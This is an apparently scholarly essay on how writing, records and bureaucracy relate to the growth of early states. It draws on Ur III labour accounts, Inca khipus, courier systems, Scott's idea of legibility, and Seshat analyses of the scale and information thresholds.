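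| Correction for a sick porter | 24 | A foreman could otherwise get credit twice for the same days |
| **Total charged** | **8,220** | |
| Work delivered and time off allowed | 6,518 | A foreman could otherwise claim work that his crew had not done |
| **Deficit carried forward** | **1,702** | The foreman remains answerable for the shortfall |

Lu-Šara needed proof that his crew had worked. When they finished a task, the official who received the work issued and sealed a tablet that listed the number of workdays, the task, the foreman and the year. For example, an official named Lugal-hegal sealed a receipt for 195 workdays of digging and irrigation. Lu-Šara probably collected these receipts during the year and took them to the accounting office, where a scribe entered them one by one.

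Englund and other specialists have found twelve of the original tablets in collections from Istanbul to Florida, so we can check parts of the account against them. One entry credits 177 workdays based on two sealed tablets. The surviving tablet is for 135 workdays, so the missing one was presumably for 42.

Transfers of men worked in a similar way, and each involved two people with opposite interests in what was recorded. The tablet from Florida records that a half-norm worker named Undaga joined Lu-Šara's crew from another foreman's at the start of the year. It has Lu-Šara's own seal, because this time he was receiving labour. He could not later deny having had Undaga, and the other foreman had good reason to keep proof that Undaga had left. When Lu-Šara sent men to work at a boathouse, the scribe credited him with 29 workdays and noted that they had been charged to another official, Ur-E'e.

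For one job, the scribe credited the crew by the volume of earth they had moved, which was 48 sar and 15⅓ shekels, or about 2,895 shekels at 60 shekels to the sar. At a norm of 10 shekels per workday, Lu-Šara received credit for about 289½ workdays. Measuring a pile of earth takes much less effort than watching men dig, and a crew gets no extra credit for working slowly.

The scribes checked closely enough to correct for a sick porter's days off. Porters had one day in ten off, so Lu-Šara received credit for 300 free days against their 3,000 days. He also received credit for the 240 days that one porter, Ea-lubi, was ill. But 24 of the free days fell during Ea-lubi's illness and had been credited twice, so the scribe charged them back to Lu-Šara.

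Apart from his old deficit, Lu-Šara owed 7,764 workdays that year and received credit for about 84 per cent of them, so his total deficit nearly quadrupled. The amount charged was an administrative norm and may have been more than his men could do, so the deficit does not show that they were idle. Lu-Šara's fate is unknown, but if a foreman with a deficit died or fled, the state could claim his household, including his property, slaves and family members. Because Lu-Šara was liable for the work of all 33 men, his superiors did not have to watch them.

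The system had weak points. A receipt recorded the number of workdays but not how well the men worked, and a foreman could collude with the official who sealed it. The historian Piotr Steinkeller has also argued that scribes wrote many Ur III tablets well after the event and in a different place, relying on memory and aids such as counting sticks. If he is right, the tablets include any errors made before the scribes wrote them.

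In *Two Ur III Texts from Umma*, Widell (2009) published a tablet listing 72 workers, and three more who were sick, under seven foremen. He found that another tablet, now in Illinois, has the same figures but no date or stated purpose, and he interprets it as a draft that a scribe made before writing the proper record. The pair shows how scribes could have avoided relying on memory. It is thin evidence for a general practice, but few drafts would survive because scribes would have reused the clay of most of them.

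Clerks kept the finished tablets in baskets with clay labels. One label describes sealed tablets that recorded slaughtered cattle over 13 years, far longer than anyone could have remembered the individual animals.

### What can be read on a khipu

Widell also argues that knotted cords or counting sticks would be far worse than writing for recording names and products. The Inca, whose empire lasted from about 1438 to 1532, are a good test of this claim. The journalist Kiona Smith writes in *Recent study shows even commoners used elaborate Inca recordkeeping knots* (2025) that Inca officials used khipus, or knotted cords, to keep track of people, taxes, livestock, cloth and beer.

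A typical khipu has a thick main cord with many thinner cords hanging from it. In 1912 the historian of mathematics Leland Locke showed that the knots on many of these cords record numbers in base ten. The lowest group of knots on a hanging cord gives the units, the next group up gives the tens, and the next gives the hundreds. An empty space means zero.

Groups of simple knots represent the digits in the tens and higher places. In the units place, a figure-eight knot represents one, and a long knot represents two to nine, depending on its number of turns. The number 304 has three simple knots, a gap and a long knot with four turns, while 41 has four simple knots and a figure-eight knot. Because only the units use these special knots, a reader can tell where one number ends and the next begins on the same cord.

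Researchers can read many of the numbers on khipus but usually can't tell what was being counted. Colour, fibre and the direction of twist may have shown this, and a trained khipu-maker could have supplied the rest from memory. About 1,400 khipus survive out of perhaps hundreds of thousands, according to Newser's *Attached to Ancient Tangled Cords*. Many of them come from looted tombs or have no known origin, so they are harder to connect with a place or an office.

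One way to study khipus is to match the numbers recorded on them. In *The Incas used mysterious stringy objects called 'khipus' to record data*, Thompson (2024) reports a numerical connection between the largest known khipu and one of the most complex. One may have drawn on the other, as Lu-Šara's account drew on receipts, but matching numbers alone do not show what either khipu was for.

Khipus may also have recorded words, but this is much less certain. Residents of the Peruvian village of San Juan de Collata keep 487 cords that they say carry messages planning an 18th-century rebellion. The science writer Bridget Alex reports that nobody alive can decipher them. The anthropologist Sabine Hyland identified 95 distinct signs in the cords from their colour, fibre and twist. Discover's *Untangling the Ancient Inca Code of Strings* describes this as enough for a writing system, but the number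 of signs doesn't show that they represented speech. The cords also date from two centuries after the Spanish conquest, when Andean people had long been familiar with the alphabet, so they may be weak evidence of Inca practice.

In a study published in 2025, chemical analysis suggested that the human hair in one khipu came from a commoner. Scholars had long thought that educated elites made khipus, partly because colonial writers said so. Hyland's university had acquired the khipu, which radiocarbon dating placed around 1498. Science News' *A 104-centimeter-long hair could rewrite recordkeeping in Inca society* reports that the main cord was made of hair 104 centimetres long, which represents more than eight years of growth.

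If commoners kept khipus, people outside the government could perhaps have checked what officials recorded about them. But the evidence is a single khipu, and the person whose hair was used may not have tied the knots. Paul, in *Human hair-based recordkeeping was widespread in Incan Empire*, adds some support from the colonial-era chronicler Felipe Guaman Poma de Ayala, who wrote that Inca women kept track of everything on khipus.

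Some khipus had purposes other than accounting. In the village of Jucul, Hyland examined cords up to about 69 metres long, with attached objects including a coca pouch and the remains of a doll. The Debrief's *Scientists Are Decoding a Mysterious Form of Writing From the Ancient Inca* reports that her work links khipus to climate observations.

### Large states without writing

Kohler and colleagues count knotted cords among writing systems, as does Kit Lee, a researcher at the University of St Andrews. Writers often treat the Inca as the one exception to a rule that empires need writing, which Lee says is only because "khipus get overlooked as a form of writing" (Michigan Public, 2025).

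The Inca case fits the rule that very large states need writing if "writing" means any durable way to store numbers. It counts against the rule if "writing" means a script that can represent any sentence, unless khipus could do that too, which nobody has shown.

Hawaii is a smaller test case, where powerful chiefs ruled whole islands without a script before Europeans arrived. Kohler and colleagues group the island of Hawaii in 1700 with societies that averaged about 48,000 people and stored information mainly in human memory. Kinship, myth, ritual and features of the landscape helped people remember. Tribute followed a fixed ritual in which a procession went around the island during an annual festival and collected goods from each district at its boundary. An official who knew the season, the route and the usual amounts had much less to record.

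Hawaiians may have used cords as well. In the 1820s the missionaries Daniel Tyerman and George Bennet described tax collectors who could neither read nor write but kept exact accounts on a single line several hundred fathoms long, with knots and tufts for the different payments. Europeans had arrived decades earlier, so the practice may not have been old.

Dahomey, a West African kingdom that France conquered in the 1890s, kept records using objects and people's memories. According to the anthropologist Melville Herskovits, who published a study of the kingdom in 1938, officials kept count of the population with pebbles in bags. Each important official also had a female counterpart in the palace who listened to his reports and remembered them, so the king could check what he said against what she remembered without any written record. But Herskovits collected his account almost forty years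 after the conquest, and his informants may have made the system sound tidier than it was.

Memory works better for shared laws than for individual accounts. In the year 1000, Iceland's law-speaker, an official who knew the laws by heart, decreed that everyone should be baptised, more than a century before anyone wrote the laws down. Icelanders could keep their laws in memory because the same laws applied to everyone and many people heard them recited. Lu-Šara's 1,702 workdays concerned only him, and the figure changed every year. A state that keeps thousands of individual balances probably needs clay, cords or some other durable record. A state that collects customary amounts from whole districts can manage with less record-keeping.

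### Coordination or control

Lu-Šara's account can be seen equally well as a tool for coordinating labour or for extracting it. His crew harvested grain, cleared canals and moved food by barge, and someone had to coordinate this work with that of other crews. But *An Interdisciplinary Overview of a Mesopotamian City and its Hinterlands* describes the Umma archive as "top-down, authoritarian management" that records almost nothing of its subjects' lives except the work they owed and delivered.

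The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss thought that early writing served mainly to help some people exploit others. In *Against the Grain*, Scott quotes him as saying that the one thing that had always accompanied writing was "the formation of cities and empires".

The political scientist James Scott argues that elites first lived off grain farmers through something like a protection racket, and that writing then served to record what they took. Cereals ripen above ground at a predictable time and store well, so a tax collector can see how much there is and take a share. Root crops are harder to tax because farmers can leave them in the ground and dig them up as needed. Mayshar (2019) similarly argues that hierarchies arose where people came to rely on grain that an elite could tax, not simply wherever farming produced more food.

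Scott wrote that history records no states based on taro or sweet potatoes. These were the staple crops of Hawaii, which some archaeologists, notably Patrick Kirch, regard as a set of early states. If they are right, Scott's claim is too strong, although states could still tend to depend on grain. It may also be relevant that Hawaii, which had no grain, did not develop writing.

Opie and Atkinson (2025) tested the order of events statistically in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation*. They mapped data on 868 cultures around the world onto a family tree of languages, because related cultures, like related primate species, are not independent cases.

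This kind of model estimates how often a trait appears or disappears along the branches of the tree, and whether that depends on another trait. If writing appears more often on branches that already have taxation than on branches without it, taxation probably came first. The Bayesian method weighs many possible histories by how well they fit the data, so the result does not depend on a single reconstruction.

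The study found that grain cultivation most likely came before states and predicted the later emergence of taxation. Writing was more likely to emerge in societies that already raised taxes, and societies did not lose it once states had formed. Intensive agriculture, which uses methods such as irrigation and fertiliser, was as likely to be a result of state formation as a cause. This finding counts against the theory that states arose simply because better farming produced a surplus.

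The study supports Scott's sequence, but Opie and Atkinson warn that their model's assumptions limit any conclusion about causes and that small samples make several results less reliable.

A model of this kind also assumes that cultures mostly inherit their traits along the language tree, but writing spreads easily between unrelated languages. People invented writing independently only a few times, so most of the cases must be societies that adopted it from others. A government that already collects taxes may be quick to adopt a neighbour's script, whatever the script's inventors used it for.

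The result also does not settle the dispute over purpose. A polity that pays officials to coordinate canals or armies must also raise taxes, so writing and taxation should occur together whether the purpose was coordination or extraction. In a popular account, *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, Opie and Atkinson add that small elites used writing to maintain extreme hierarchies. That may be true, but it is an interpretation that goes beyond the order of events they tested.

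In *Writing and the State*, Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan (2024) study writing's effect on state capacity between 3500 and 2900 BC in 32 polities in Mesopotamia, the region where writing began. They consider, among other things, what these polities built. Even a clear link between writing and construction would fit both views, because a ruler can use forced labour to build a canal that everyone needs.

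The earliest tablets show more clearly that writing was used for control than that it was used for taxation. The accounts Englund analyses deal with rations, offerings and labour inside large households, not with taxes on independent farmers. About fifty of them list labourers by sex and age in the same format that scribes used for livestock, with the same sign for children as for young animals. Englund thinks many of these labourers were slaves captured from neighbouring peoples, but he cautions that the format may not reveal how the scribes thought about them.

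By the Ur III period, the system certainly included taxation. Twenty-two provinces or regions took turns supplying the state with labour, livestock and crops, and Notizia (2022) notes in *Institutional Lending Practices in the Ur III Period (ca. 2110–2003 BC)* that this could be a heavy burden. But the receipts also gave a foreman some protection. Without them, Lu-Šara would have had no proof of the work his crew had done, and the temple could have held him to all 8,220 workdays.

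## Governing at a distance through offices and files

Lu-Šara's sealed receipts protected him only if the accounting office would still accept them months later, even if the official who sealed them had died or moved on. People had to treat the seal as the mark of an office and not just of the man who held it. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) put such offices at the centre of his account of bureaucracy, by which he meant government by appointed, salaried officials who hold fixed offices in a hierarchy, follow general rules and keep written files.

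### What offices, rules and files do

Each of these features helps a government deal with more people, or with people farther away. An office continues when its holder changes, so a village headman can write to the governor without knowing who that is this year. Rules let officials settle questions without consulting the ruler. If 100 district officials each ask the ruler ten questions a week, and each answer takes ten minutes, the ruler needs about 167 of the week's 168 hours to answer them. A rule that settles nine in ten of these questions reduces this to about 17 hours. Files let a new official look up what the last one decided, instead of relying on someone's memory.

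A ruler who appoints officials can choose and dismiss them instead of accepting the heirs of local families. Paying them salaries makes their income depend on the ruler rather than on the people they govern. But salaries require taxes, and rules written for ordinary cases often fit unusual ones badly.

Few early states had all these features. *Modeling the Evolution of Bureaucracy* (Spencer 2014) points out that a chiefdom already has a permanent office, which passes to another member of the elite when the chief dies, but lacks specialists under the chief. *On State Formation and Territorial Expansion* (Claessen and Hagesteijn 2012) accepts that early states had a hierarchy and some specialists, but argues that they usually lacked appointment, salaries and discipline in Weber's sense. Specialists worked mainly at the centre. Officials in the regions handled every kind of business and took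 much of their income from local people, which made them fairly independent of the ruler. The Ur III state, with its labour norms and annual accounts, was probably closer to Weber's description than most.

### A day's walk from the capital

Before a state had many such officials, its reach depended largely on how far people could walk. In 1975 the archaeologist Colin Renfrew described an "early state module", a central place with a hinterland of about 1,500 square kilometres. Neighbouring centres were often about 40 kilometres apart. Centres spaced evenly at that distance would each have nearly 1,400 square kilometres, which is close to Renfrew's figure.

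Johnson found the same pattern on the Susiana Plain, where administrative control reached about 20 kilometres from a major centre. A person can walk that far and back in eight hours at five kilometres an hour. Johnson thought the limit probably reflected the time and effort it took rural people to travel to the centre and take part in its economy. Spencer puts the limit for a chiefdom at 25 to 30 kilometres, reasoning that the chief personally had to reach the edge of the territory and return the same day. At the same pace, that trip would take 10 to 12 hours and leave little time for business.

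*Izapa and the Development of Early American States* (University at Albany, 2021) reports the archaeologist Robert Rosenswig's stronger claim that nearly all hierarchical societies have stayed within the range of a one-day return journey. He argues that independent kingdoms therefore tend to have capitals at least 30 kilometres apart. The capitals of Izapa and its neighbours, on the Pacific coast of southern Mexico and Guatemala, were about 30 kilometres apart some 2,300 years ago.

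This spacing is weaker evidence for a travel limit than it seems. Capitals 30 kilometres apart have borders about 15 kilometres away, and Izapa's 450 square kilometres would fit in a circle with a radius of 12 kilometres. Its rulers could have travelled farther than that in a day, so neighbours may have limited their territory before travel time did.

Armies could go farther than administrators because they did not have to return the same day. *Late Classic Maya Political Structure, Polity Size, and Warfare Arenas* (Chase and Chase, 2016) applies the archaeologist Ross Hassig's calculations for Aztec armies to the Maya. Each person ate 0.95 kilograms of maize a day, and there was one porter for every two warriors. Two warriors and their porter would need about 23 kilograms for eight days, which Hassig divides into three days marching out, one fighting, one resting and three marching back.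 At 19 kilometres a day, the army could fight nearly 60 kilometres from home.

Chase and Chase conclude that a Maya capital could directly control at most about 11,300 square kilometres, the area within a 60-kilometre radius and several times the early state module. Their evidence fits this limit only roughly. Of the 33 attacks they list, 13 were between places more than 60 kilometres apart. They expect some longer-range fighting where two capitals' ranges overlap, and border towns could resupply an army. But they also estimate that Caracol controlled well over 12,000 square kilometres at its height. Sixty kilometres is better understood as the distance at which control became difficult than as a fixed boundary.

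### Delegating part of a ruler's authority

A ruler can extend control by adding a level of administration. Suppose a capital controls everything within 20 kilometres, an area of 1,257 square kilometres. If it places subordinate centres at that distance and each controls the land up to 20 kilometres further out, the radius doubles and the area can grow to about 5,000 square kilometres. Nobody has to travel more than 20 kilometres to the next centre.

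Adding a level of hierarchy can also save work even when distance is not a problem. In Johnson's 1978 model for Redman and colleagues, adding a superior over the coordinators starts to reduce total work at 24 information sources, when there are six coordinators. But states do not always add a level when they need one, and Johnson describes the early state on the Susiana Plain as having collapsed instead.

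The person in charge of a subordinate centre may take it over. The archaeologist Henry Wright argued in 1977 that this danger is much greater in a chiefdom than in a state. A chief's authority is not divided into separate jobs, so a deputy sent to a distant valley has to judge its disputes, collect its food and command its warriors. Someone who does all three has everything needed to rebel. A chief therefore does best not to delegate, which keeps the territory small.

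A state can delegate part of its authority instead. If one official collects the grain, another commands the garrison and a third hears lawsuits, none of them can easily break away without the other two. Wright thought rulers of states should divide authority as much as possible. The drawback is that officials with narrow duties have to coordinate with one another or refer problems to a common superior.

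Spencer's 2010 model of territorial expansion uses this distinction to explain how the first states formed. A chiefdom's growth slows as its territory approaches the limit of what the chief can control. The chiefdom then either declines or begins to extract resources from places beyond that limit. To hold those places, the ruler has to send out officials with narrow powers, and the new revenue pays for more officials and further expansion. Spencer therefore expects conquest and bureaucracy to appear at about the same time, whereas older accounts usually placed expansion well after a state had formed.

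His main case is Monte Albán in the Valley of Oaxaca. By 300–100 BC it had about 17,000 inhabitants and stood at the top of four levels of settlement, which archaeologists generally take as a sign of a state. A smaller centre in the same valley, El Palenque, had a royal palace and a temple precinct with specialized buildings. Excavators have not yet found comparable buildings of that date at Monte Albán, but Spencer and his colleague Elsa Redmond suspect they lie beneath later ones.

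Claessen and Hagesteijn object that the model does not establish whether conquest or the state came first. Spencer replies that each caused the other. This is plausible, but archaeologists working with a phase 200 years long can hardly distinguish it from a state forming first and beginning its conquests 50 years later.

They also list cases that don't fit. Many Mesopotamian city-states formed without expanding, and the Huron and Iroquois expanded without forming states. The Mesopotamian cases are the more serious problem, because Spencer counts Mesopotamia among the six places where states first arose independently. In early Angkor, rulers conquered neighbouring polities but soon lost them. Claessen and Hagesteijn attribute the losses to distance, forests and the lack of a shared belief in the conqueror's right to rule. Offices alone may not hold a territory if people there see no reason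 to obey the officials.

Successful states do not always divide authority as Wright recommended. *Theoretical analysis of currency reform and national governance challenges* describes Joseon Korea, founded in 1392, where local chiefs held administrative, judicial and military powers together. But the king appointed them, and the power to replace an official may partly substitute for keeping the official's duties narrow.

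Delegation does not require writing. According to *Organizational complexity and demographic scale in primary states*, the Hawaiian state, which had no script, had six levels of territory and administration, the lowest being its 1,211 local communities.

How much a state delegates may depend on its enemies. *State Formation and Bureaucratization* compares the rival states of China between 770 and 221 BC, measuring centralization by the number of counties, which were districts under direct state control. The more centralized states were near the edges of the region and attacked others more often, while the less centralized ones were in the middle and faced more threats. Local lords may have been better at defending their own land, and central officials better at raising forces to fight elsewhere.

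### Relay runners and mounted couriers

Rulers of empires could speed up messages even when officials and armies travelled slowly. In the fifth century BC, the Greek historian Herodotus wrote that the Persian Royal Road from Sardis to Susa was 13,500 stades long (roughly 2,400 kilometres) and took 90 days on foot. He also described royal couriers who passed messages from rider to rider. Most modern estimates put the couriers' time over the same route at one to two weeks.

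Inca runners worked in short stages along the mountain roads. Spanish chroniclers credited them with about 50 leagues a day, commonly taken as 240 kilometres. A relay could achieve this by averaging ten kilometres an hour, day and night. *The Speed of the Roman Imperial Post* (Ramsay, 1925) estimates that the post normally covered about 50 Roman miles a day, though urgent news could travel much faster.

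| Means of travel | Approximate distance per day | Days to cover 2,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on the Royal Road | 27 km | 74 |
| Roman post, normal speed | 75 km | 27 |
| Persian couriers | 170–340 km | 6–12 |
| Inca runners | 240 km | 8 |

The comparison is rough because the Inca figure is probably closer to the best a relay could do than to an average, while the Roman figure describes routine business. The systems also carried messages differently. The Roman biographer Suetonius wrote that Augustus first stationed young men at intervals along the roads but later supplied carriages, so that one messenger could make the whole journey and answer questions on arrival. A relay of fresh runners is faster, but each handover adds a chance of control loss, and the last runner knows nothing about events where the message began.

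A Roman governor 2,000 kilometres from the emperor would have waited about 54 days for a reply by ordinary post. Even at the speed of the Persian couriers, the exchange would have taken 12 to 24 days, long enough for a revolt to spread far. The governor therefore needed standing rules and enough authority to act before a reply came.

### Making people and land legible

A governor who sends for instructions also has to describe the local situation in terms that someone far away can understand. James Scott called this legibility in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Local arrangements are often clear only to the people who live with them. Villagers may measure land by the seed it needs or the days it takes to plough, and know a man by his father's name and his trade. An official in the capital cannot add up such measures or find that man on a tax roll.

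Governments have imposed common units, censuses, land registers and permanent surnames. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered families to take surnames from a printed catalogue. Joseon officials used identity tags and a system of mutual responsibility among neighbours to track people's details and movements. Land registers may protect owners, but they may also make the land easier to take. *Explaining the emergence of land-use frontiers* describes how states and companies survey and record areas at the edges of settled land so that they can tax or govern them. In the Ethiopian case it discusses, land markets also made landholdings visible to private investors, which can help them acquire land.

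Such standards save work. If 1,000 villages each use their own measure of land, a clerk needs 1,000 conversions to compare their taxes, all of which a shared measure makes unnecessary. But a register that lists only each field's area and owner leaves out who may graze animals there after the harvest, or which corner floods every few years. Officials who have only the register may not know that anything is missing.

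According to Scott, most rural Tanzanians in the early 1970s lived in scattered homesteads, which made it hard for officials to provide services or direct farming. Between 1973 and 1976 the government moved at least five million people into planned villages, often by force. Officials often put the houses in rows along roads to make the settlements easier to reach and supervise.

The plans left out the reasons for the old pattern. Farmers spread their plots over different soils, moved them when the ground was exhausted and lived near enough to guard their crops. Many now had to walk a long way to usable land or farm unfamiliar soil, and growing so much in one place wore the soil out faster. Food production fell and imports rose sharply. Drought also caused part of the shortage. Some villagers did gain easier access to schools and clinics.

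Scott argues that legibility leads to such disasters only when officials also have great confidence in their plan and enough power to impose it, and the people affected are too weak to resist. The farmers knew what was wrong with many of the sites. The government could have learned this from them, but its officials sent orders far more readily than they accepted objections from below.

Many states never achieve even a complete register. Before the First World War, German officials had tried to govern much of the same territory as part of German East Africa. *Prohibited Comparisons?* describes three levels of colonial administration: local stations, each colony's governor, and Berlin. Authority at these levels was divided and often overlapped, and officials never permanently fixed the boundaries of the territory they administered. The formal hierarchy was poor evidence of how closely anyone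 governed a district in East Africa.

### How few officials an empire needed

The number of officials in early empires shows how much of the governing they left to others. In *Taxes and Trade in the Roman Empire*, Keith Hopkins (1980) estimated that about 150 senior administrators governed the Roman provinces in the second century AD, roughly one for every 350,000 to 400,000 people. He estimated one for every 15,000 people in southern China in the twelfth century. Both governments ruled populations of similar size without modern communications, so technology cannot explain a difference that large.

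The British civil service had about 540,000 staff in 2024, according to the government's *Civil Service Statistics*, or about one for every 130 residents. The Roman figure leaves out soldiers, clerks and the emperor's slaves, so Britain's senior civil servants are a better comparison than the whole service. There were more than 7,000 of them, about one for every 9,000 to 10,000 people, which is still around forty times the Roman proportion.

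These numbers correspond to very different kinds of government. A Roman governor could hear important lawsuits, command troops and make sure his province paid its taxes. But he depended on city councils to divide the tax among households and collect most of it, and he could not have checked each household's income. British officials can assess the income of millions of taxpayers and pay each pensioner a different amount, partly because they have far more staff and partly because computers apply the rules to most cases.

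Many states, like Rome, left much to local people. *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) argues that people everywhere have local groups and leaders, so a state always imposes its authority on communities that already have some way of governing themselves. A ruler who leaves those arrangements in place needs fewer officials. The tax collectors in the core regions of late imperial China likewise left most public business other than taxation to people outside the administration.

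According to a historian whom Claessen and Hagesteijn quote, the king of early Ghana, a West African trading state, wanted relationships with groups that could supply soldiers, servants and grain. He had little interest in controlling territory as such. He did not need to know how a group chose its soldiers or settled a quarrel over a field, so his state could add another group without taking on most of its decisions. But the state's members then had little part in one another's affairs. An empire built this way could have millions of subjects and still be much less integrated than a !Kung camp of 40.

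## Whether societies must improve their information systems before they can grow further

A foreman's receipts and a governor's files show how records help people run a large polity, but testing whether polities in general stop growing until they have such records requires comparable data on many polities over long periods. Researchers have mostly looked for these data in Seshat: Global History Databank, which was begun around 2010 and which Ellyson also used.

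### What Seshat contains

Seshat divides the world into regions roughly 100 kilometres across, such as the Konya Plain in Turkey, and describes the polity that controlled each region at 100-year intervals. If a region held many small independent villages, the coders describe a typical one. The full databank has more than 1,500 variables. The studies that matter most here used an early version with 30 regions, three from each of ten parts of the world, where complex societies had appeared early, late or in between. That version has 414 observations of 285 polities, dating from the Neolithic to just before industrialization. Four of the observations are of Iceland: the independent Commonwealth in 1000, 1100 and 1200, and the island under foreign rule in 1300.

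Peter Turchin and his colleagues combined 51 of the variables into nine characteristics. Four describe scale: population, territory, the size of the largest settlement and the number of levels of hierarchy. Five describe government, infrastructure, writing, kinds of texts and money. Evidence on early polities is often missing or disputed by experts, so the researchers used multiple imputation. They gave each uncertain value a range of possibilities and drew from it 20 times to produce 20 complete versions of the dataset.

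Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of variables along which cases differ most, called the first component. Turchin, Currie and Whitehouse (2018), in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, used this method and found that the first component captured 77 per cent of the variation in the nine characteristics. All nine contribute to it about equally, so it works as an overall complexity score. Turchin and colleagues concluded that societies around the world had become complex in much the same way, with the nine characteristics increasing together.

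### Growth in scale, then in records and money, then in scale again

The second component captures only 6 per cent of the variation, and the 2018 study left it aside. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, argued that a small component can still contain a clear pattern. They gave the example of points along a wave, where nearly all the variation is in how far along a point is, yet its height follows an exact rule.

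The table gives their figures for how strongly each characteristic goes with each component, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Characteristic | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | 0.85 | −0.35 |
| Largest settlement | 0.89 | −0.27 |
| Population | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| Levels of hierarchy | 0.90 | −0.15 |
| Government | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Infrastructure | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Texts | 0.92 | 0.24 |
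| Money | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Writing | 0.87 | 0.31 |

The second component measures the balance between a polity's information systems and its scale. A polity scores high if it has more writing, money and texts than others of similar complexity, and low if it is large for its information systems.

Shin and colleagues ordered the observations by complexity score, which runs from about −6 to 4, and calculated a moving average of the information balance. The average fell until the complexity score reached about −2.5, rose until about −0.5 and then fell again. They interpreted this as three phases, in which polities grow first mainly in scale, then mainly in information processing and exchange, and then mainly in scale again. They called the first turning point the Scale Threshold and the second the Information Threshold, and described both as porous zones rather than sharp boundaries.

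Kohler and colleagues translated the thresholds into numbers of people, using example polities close to each:

| | Scale Threshold | Information Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity score | about −2.5 | about −0.5 |
| Population (median; mean) | 22,750; 48,000 | 87,000; 300,000 |
| Largest settlement (median; mean) | 5,400; 9,400 | 7,000; 14,000 |
| Examples | Iceland in 1000, Hawaii in 1700 | Latium in 700 BC, the Yemeni coastal plain in 1700 |

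These figures are sometimes quoted as ranges, such as 23,000 to 48,000 people, but the endpoints are only the median and the mean. The polities themselves must vary much more widely. The figures for the largest settlement also overlap between the two thresholds, so a polity whose largest town has 8,000 people could be at either one.

Shin and colleagues illustrate the sequence with the Kansai region of Japan. It scored −0.57 in AD 400, just short of the Information Threshold, and 0.20 in AD 500. By 600, when it scored 1.64, it had a palace, a treasury, and a script and fiscal policies modelled on China's. The dominant clan's territory expanded considerably in the fifth and sixth centuries, and Shin and colleagues presume that these advances helped. But the expansion began at least as early as most of the advances they list, so the case is about as consistent with expansion coming first.

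In the Americas, few polities in the sample reached the Scale Threshold. Cahokia, the largest settlement of the mound-building societies near the Mississippi, came closest to it in AD 1200, with a score of −2.57. Shin and colleagues think American polities stayed small because they lacked animals that could carry people or heavy loads, and that writing was rare there because small polities had little need for it.

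Shin and colleagues also suggest that some polities collapse because they outgrow their information systems. This might explain collapses with no obvious outside cause, such as those of the maize-farming chiefdoms of the American Midwest and Southeast, which repeatedly grew more complex and then fell apart. They concede that disputed successions, wars and bad harvests may be enough to explain these collapses, and that the Seshat databank is too small to test the idea.

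### Why durable records might be the bottleneck

The thresholds are only turning points on a graph. To explain them, Kohler and colleagues propose that a lack of persistent records, and perhaps of money, limits growth. In a small society most exchanges are direct, and people can tolerate a little waste or misunderstanding in each. In a large economy exchanges depend on one another, so the losses multiply, as control loss does along a chain of command.

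The labour needed to run a record system explains why small polities do without one. If scribes, schools and archives take the labour of 500 people, that is 10% of a polity of 5,000 but only 0.5% of a polity of 100,000. Kohler and colleagues therefore expect the benefits of record systems to outweigh the labour only above a certain size. In their argument, growth first makes record systems practical, and information allows further growth only in the later step, from the Scale Threshold onward.

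They leave open what enforces the thresholds. Competition could enforce them by eliminating polities that spent too much or too little on scribes. Alternatively, the thresholds could follow from the limits of human cognition, as in Johnson's theory, in which case even a society alone on Earth would run into them. They also discuss the anthropologist Jack Goody, who made the narrower claim decades earlier that bureaucratic states, though not necessarily all states, require writing.

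Kohler and colleagues worked with regional specialists to test the model on places outside the original sample, and judged that the cases fitted "more or less well". Chaco Canyon, the centre of the largest polity in the ancient northern Southwest of the United States, had no writing. But its people built roads and a network of hilltop shrines, probably for signalling, across some 160,000 square kilometres. This suggests that they worked hard to overcome distance, but it does not show that writing would have let them expand further.

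The Classic Maya and many Greek city-states are harder to fit into the model, because they had elaborate writing in small polities. Shin and colleagues had reported that no society in their data combined sophisticated information processing with small size, but the data included neither the Maya nor the classical Greeks. Kohler and colleagues reply that the relevant population may be the whole network of polities that traded and exchanged ideas. That is reasonable for explaining where an invention came from, but less convincing as a defence of the model. Almost any small literate polity has neighbours, so researchers who can count either the polity or its network will seldom find a case that doesn't fit. Counting the network also changes the question from how large a polity can grow to how many people can share a culture.

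The archaeologists Gary Feinman and David Carballo looked at 30 cases in Mesoamerica and found only a weak correlation between a polity's size and how elaborate its writing was. They think the form of government mattered as much as scale. At Teotihuacan, where they believe rule was more collective, leaders may have relied more on speeches to crowds in public spaces, which leave no texts.

### The same curve without a stall

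The bottleneck argument predicts that growth slows when a polity has outgrown its records. But the graph of the thresholds has no time axis, so it can't show whether a polity spent a decade or a thousand years near a score of −2.5. If every polity grew by a steady 20 per cent a century, and began adopting writing and money at 50,000 people and finished by 300,000, about ten centuries later, the information balance would show the same fall, rise and fall that Shin and colleagues found, without growth ever slowing.

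Seshat's way of measuring information may also contribute to the pattern. Its money scale runs from 0 for none to 6 for paper currency. A village with no money or writing is at the bottom of both scales, so at first it can become more complex mainly by growing. An empire that already has paper money and a full script is at the top, so again only its size can change much. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that this ceiling may explain why the largest polities look so alike. They also tested whether it could explain why complexity scores cluster in two groups and concluded that it probably could not, but this clustering is a different pattern from the rise and fall of the information balance.

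The analysis also makes the two components uncorrelated across the whole sample. If the average information balance varies systematically with complexity, it must therefore change direction at least once, whether or not the model is right. The evidence for the model comes from where the turns occur and which characteristics cause them.

Shin and colleagues' best reply to these doubts is that they also traced each region through time. Between the two thresholds, nearly all the Old World regions moved toward more information relative to scale, so the middle phase is unlikely to come from comparing unrelated societies. But they did not measure whether growth had slowed beforehand or sped up afterwards. Kohler and colleagues, who call the model tentative and a "framing device", say they have not measured this either.

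### Problems with the data

The two clusters also complicate the 2018 result. Most polities in the sample are either fairly simple or fairly complex, and Shin and colleagues explain in the paper's *Supplementary Information* that this makes the figure of 77 per cent unreliable. When they analysed each cluster separately, its main axis captured only about half the variation. Much of the 77 per cent thus reflects the gap between small and large societies rather than how either kind develops.

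Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, also found two broad groups in a later version of the data, with five smaller groups inside them. Shin and colleagues could roughly reproduce the gap between the two broad groups by assuming that regions enter the databank at different dates, mostly at low scores, and then drift upward under the same rules everywhere, so the gap may not be a barrier that societies have trouble crossing.

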